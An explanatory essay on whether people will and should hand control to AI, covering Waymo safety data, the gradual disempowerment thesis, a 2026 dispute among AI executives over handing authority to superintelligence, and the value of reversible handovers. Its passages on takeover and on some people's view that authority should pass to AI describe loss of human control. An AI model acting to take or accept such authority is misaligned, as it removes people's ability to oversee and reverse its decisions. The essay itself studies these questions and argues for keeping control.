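People also rebuild their surroundings to suit their main users. Once machines do most of the trading in a financial market, the market can run too fast for any person to follow. Anyone who wants to trade then needs a machine, much as people already need lawyers to deal with the courts.

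### Driving as a test case

AI Impacts begins with cars, where human control "may soon become disadvantageous and rare". Driving is a useful test because there is good evidence on whether machines do it better. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the American driverless taxi company, published a comparison with human drivers in *Traffic Injury Prevention*. It covered 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel.

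To make the comparison fair, the researchers estimated how often human drivers crash in the same cities and on the same kinds of road. They gave more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, and allowed for minor injuries not reported to the police. They counted Waymo's crashes whoever was at fault. Its cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death than the estimate for human drivers, and 92% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

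These differences are probably too large for flaws in the method to explain them all, but the comparison has limits. The researchers worked for the company. The human average includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so the differences would be smaller for a careful driver. Deaths are too rare to measure over 56.7 million miles. Americans have about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so ordinary human driving would be expected to cause only about 0.7 over that distance.

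So driving meets the argument's conditions fairly well, and machines already make the driving decisions on some trips. The passenger still chooses the destination, and legislators still set the speed limit and decide who pays after a crash. Some authority has moved to Waymo's staff, who choose how cautiously the cars pull out into traffic and which districts they serve.

People have also taken such decisions back. In October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a rival company, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car knocked her into its path. Within weeks, California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits, and its cars stopped carrying passengers there. The officials could do this without driving or perceiving better than the cars, but they needed accurate information, and they accused Cruise of misrepresenting its cars' safety. It also helped that the city could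 manage without Cruise, because humans still drove nearly all the other cars.

Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, and they note that engineers designed today's roads and junctions for drivers of that speed. They expect that once people stop driving, engineers can rebuild the roads for machines that process thousands of bits per second. Cars might then cross a junction from four directions at once, without traffic lights and with gaps of a fraction of a second. A regulator who suspended the cars on such roads would bring the city to a halt, because people couldn't safely drive there themselves.

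Even then, residents could choose their destinations and vote for different rules. People can hand over all driving and still have control, as long as they keep the decisions that govern it. It is harder to keep that control in a city that also uses AI to plan its roads, set its speed limits, investigate its crashes and tell voters how well everything is working.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues think handovers could reach that level throughout society without any AI seeking power and without a sudden jump in what AI can do. They argue that economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems can't run without people. An employer who needs workers has to pay them, and a state that needs soldiers and taxpayers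 has to keep them alive and reasonably cooperative. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed people to run.

AI that replaces human work would weaken people's influence as workers and as consumers. A strike has little force if the company can run without the strikers. Wages also pay for much of what people buy. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

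Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay well off but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. An invented example shows how close the two can be. Suppose an economy's total spending is 100 and people account for 70 of it. AI then makes the economy twenty times as large, and people's share falls to 7%. They now spend 0.07 × 2,000 = 140, twice as much as before, although the other 93% of the economy serves other purposes. If goods cost the same, people are richer. But the supply of land is fixed, and if its price has risen twentyfold along with the economy, 140 buys only a tenth of the land that 70 used to buy.

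Each loss could make the next one harder to resist. People might use the state to protect their place in the economy, but companies that profit from AI could spend some of their growing wealth on influencing politicians and public opinion. People would also find it harder to resist through culture if AI produced most news and entertainment. The paper compares their position with that of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures have little influence on the states they live in.

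*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios, including this one, share the assumption that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose power. That assumption is open to doubt because AI companies need customers, electricity and political permission. If millions of people lost their wages, they would buy less and might vote to close data centres, which could slow the process long before it was complete.

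Oil-rich countries offer a partial test of the claim about states, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of taxes. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits and little political power, as the theory predicts. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can survive when a state depends less on its taxpayers, if they are already in place. But Norway still needs its citizens as workers, soldiers and officials, so it doesn't show what would happen if a state didn't need its citizens at all.

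Although people would still own the machines, shareholders who can't follow what a company does have little real authority over it. They can tell it to serve human customers, whatever its AI would do otherwise, but the managers they rely on may themselves be approving whatever the AI proposes.

The individual mechanisms are plausible, and some already operate on a small scale. Nobody has shown how strong they are together, or whether people would respond in time. The paper supports the view that separate handovers can add up to a loss of control, but not that they will.

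### Will control pass, and should it?

In November 2026 several leaders of AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Some of their claims were forecasts that control will pass to such AI, and others were judgments about whether it should.

Axios started the sharpest exchange on 25 November. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic, which makes Claude. They described a consensus among some employees that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Proponents give the example of driving, which they say people should do much less or not at all once statistics show that machines drive more safely. They add that if AI could also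 cure diseases and prevent disasters better than people can, refusing to hand over control might be irrational or even unethical.

Mills linked this view to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei had told *The New York Times* in February that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson replied that Amodei has often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

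Executives at two of Anthropic's rivals had already said people should stay in charge, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in exchange for all their control, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports.

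Amodei answered Axios the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit printed in full in *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said turning over governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He doubts the long-standing claim by supporters of autocracy that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy, but thinks people shouldn't give up self-determination even if the claim were true. He thinks the same reasoning rules out government by AI. Axios stood by its report, according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026).

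Amodei also accused the article of confusing AI governing society, which he rejects, with AI completing a task such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He wrote that automating tasks will save many lives, but that it may be worth limiting where it threatens jobs, where people can't trust the AI's work, or where they would rather do the task themselves.

Williams (2026) disputes Amodei's denial in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, arguing that it is reasonable to infer that he supports a handover from his own writing and from clearer statements by other Anthropic leaders. Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that a democratic process would have started by asking the public whether to build such AI at all.

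The distinction between governing and completing tasks works well for driving. It works less well if Kulveit and colleagues are right that people could lose much of their control over society through tasks alone. A parliament might never give AI a vote, but if its members had AI draft the laws, summarise the evidence and answer letters from voters, much of the real authority would have moved to AI. The distinction is also hard to apply to building new AI systems. Writing software is a task, but the software may determine what later machines can do and how well people can control them. Amodei treats this as an exception, and wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models without meaningful human supervision. The Straits Times notes that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that Amodei didn't say where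 the line should be.

Separating what the participants expect from what they want makes them easier to compare. Nash reports Wang's forecast in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*, and Business Today reports Altman's concern about accidental transfers in *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

| | Will control pass to AI? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Some Anthropic employees, as Mills reports | Yes | In many cases |
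| Amodei | AI that builds AI could outrun human control | Many tasks, but not government |
| Wang | "Hard to imagine" people keeping control of AI 1,000 times smarter | No |
| Altman | It could happen by accident as well as on purpose | No |
| Ball | Market competition pushes that way | No |

Wang and the Anthropic employees make similar forecasts but reach opposite judgments. Crash statistics can't settle that disagreement. They show that machines drive more safely, which is a strong reason to let them drive, but a society could accept that and still refuse to let machines choose its goals. Ball would refuse because, he argues, people built civilisation and are entitled to keep directing it. The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* calls this argument inadequate because it doesn't say what people would use their control for. The article also raises the concern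 that Ball's remedies would leave a few companies in charge of AI.

There is also a case for keeping control that doesn't depend on the value of self-government. Suppose that handing over some set of decisions has a 90% chance of bringing 10 units of benefit and a 10% chance of doing 100 units of harm. If nobody can reverse the handover, its average value is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1.

If people would notice the harm and take the decisions back after losing only 5 units, the average is

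0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5 = 8.5.

The same machine is worth trusting in the second case but not in the first. Someone who cares only about results should therefore welcome driverless cars on today's roads, where people can still take over, but be much more careful about a handover of control that nobody could undo.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, draw a stronger conclusion in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. They call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, arguing that even an AI whose aims match ours perfectly could slip beyond our control if it were too far beyond our understanding. Amodei published his own proposal the same day. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI wants the companies to agree on the limits, while Amodei wants a law that would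 let public agencies or licensed testers block a model. Competition gives companies a reason to break a voluntary agreement, so a law would address that problem more directly, provided it also bound developers in other countries.

### Decisions that can't wait for better machines

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could soon compress a century of technological progress into a decade, and that people can't leave all the resulting decisions to future AI. It disputes the view, held by some people who expect superintelligence, that developers only need to give AI the right aims beforehand and it can then deal with everything else.

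One reason is timing. Some dangers, such as new weapons, may arrive before any AI that people could trust to handle them. Some solutions also work only if people agree on them early. Countries might accept a treaty to share power while none of them knows who will lead in AI, but a country that has already won has little incentive to sign. Rules about who may own resources in space, or what rights digital minds should have, could be similarly hard to change once somebody benefits from them.

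Better advice wouldn't remove the difficulty, because people would still need time to consider it. The paper imagines the twentieth century at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have taken a much riskier course.

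Time pressure is also one of the strongest reasons to hand a decision to a machine. A president with 20 minutes to respond might let an AI choose, even if he had intended to decide himself. Leaders who want to keep a decision in human hands may therefore have to arrange more time in advance, for example by agreeing with a rival that neither will launch missiles on a computer's warning alone.
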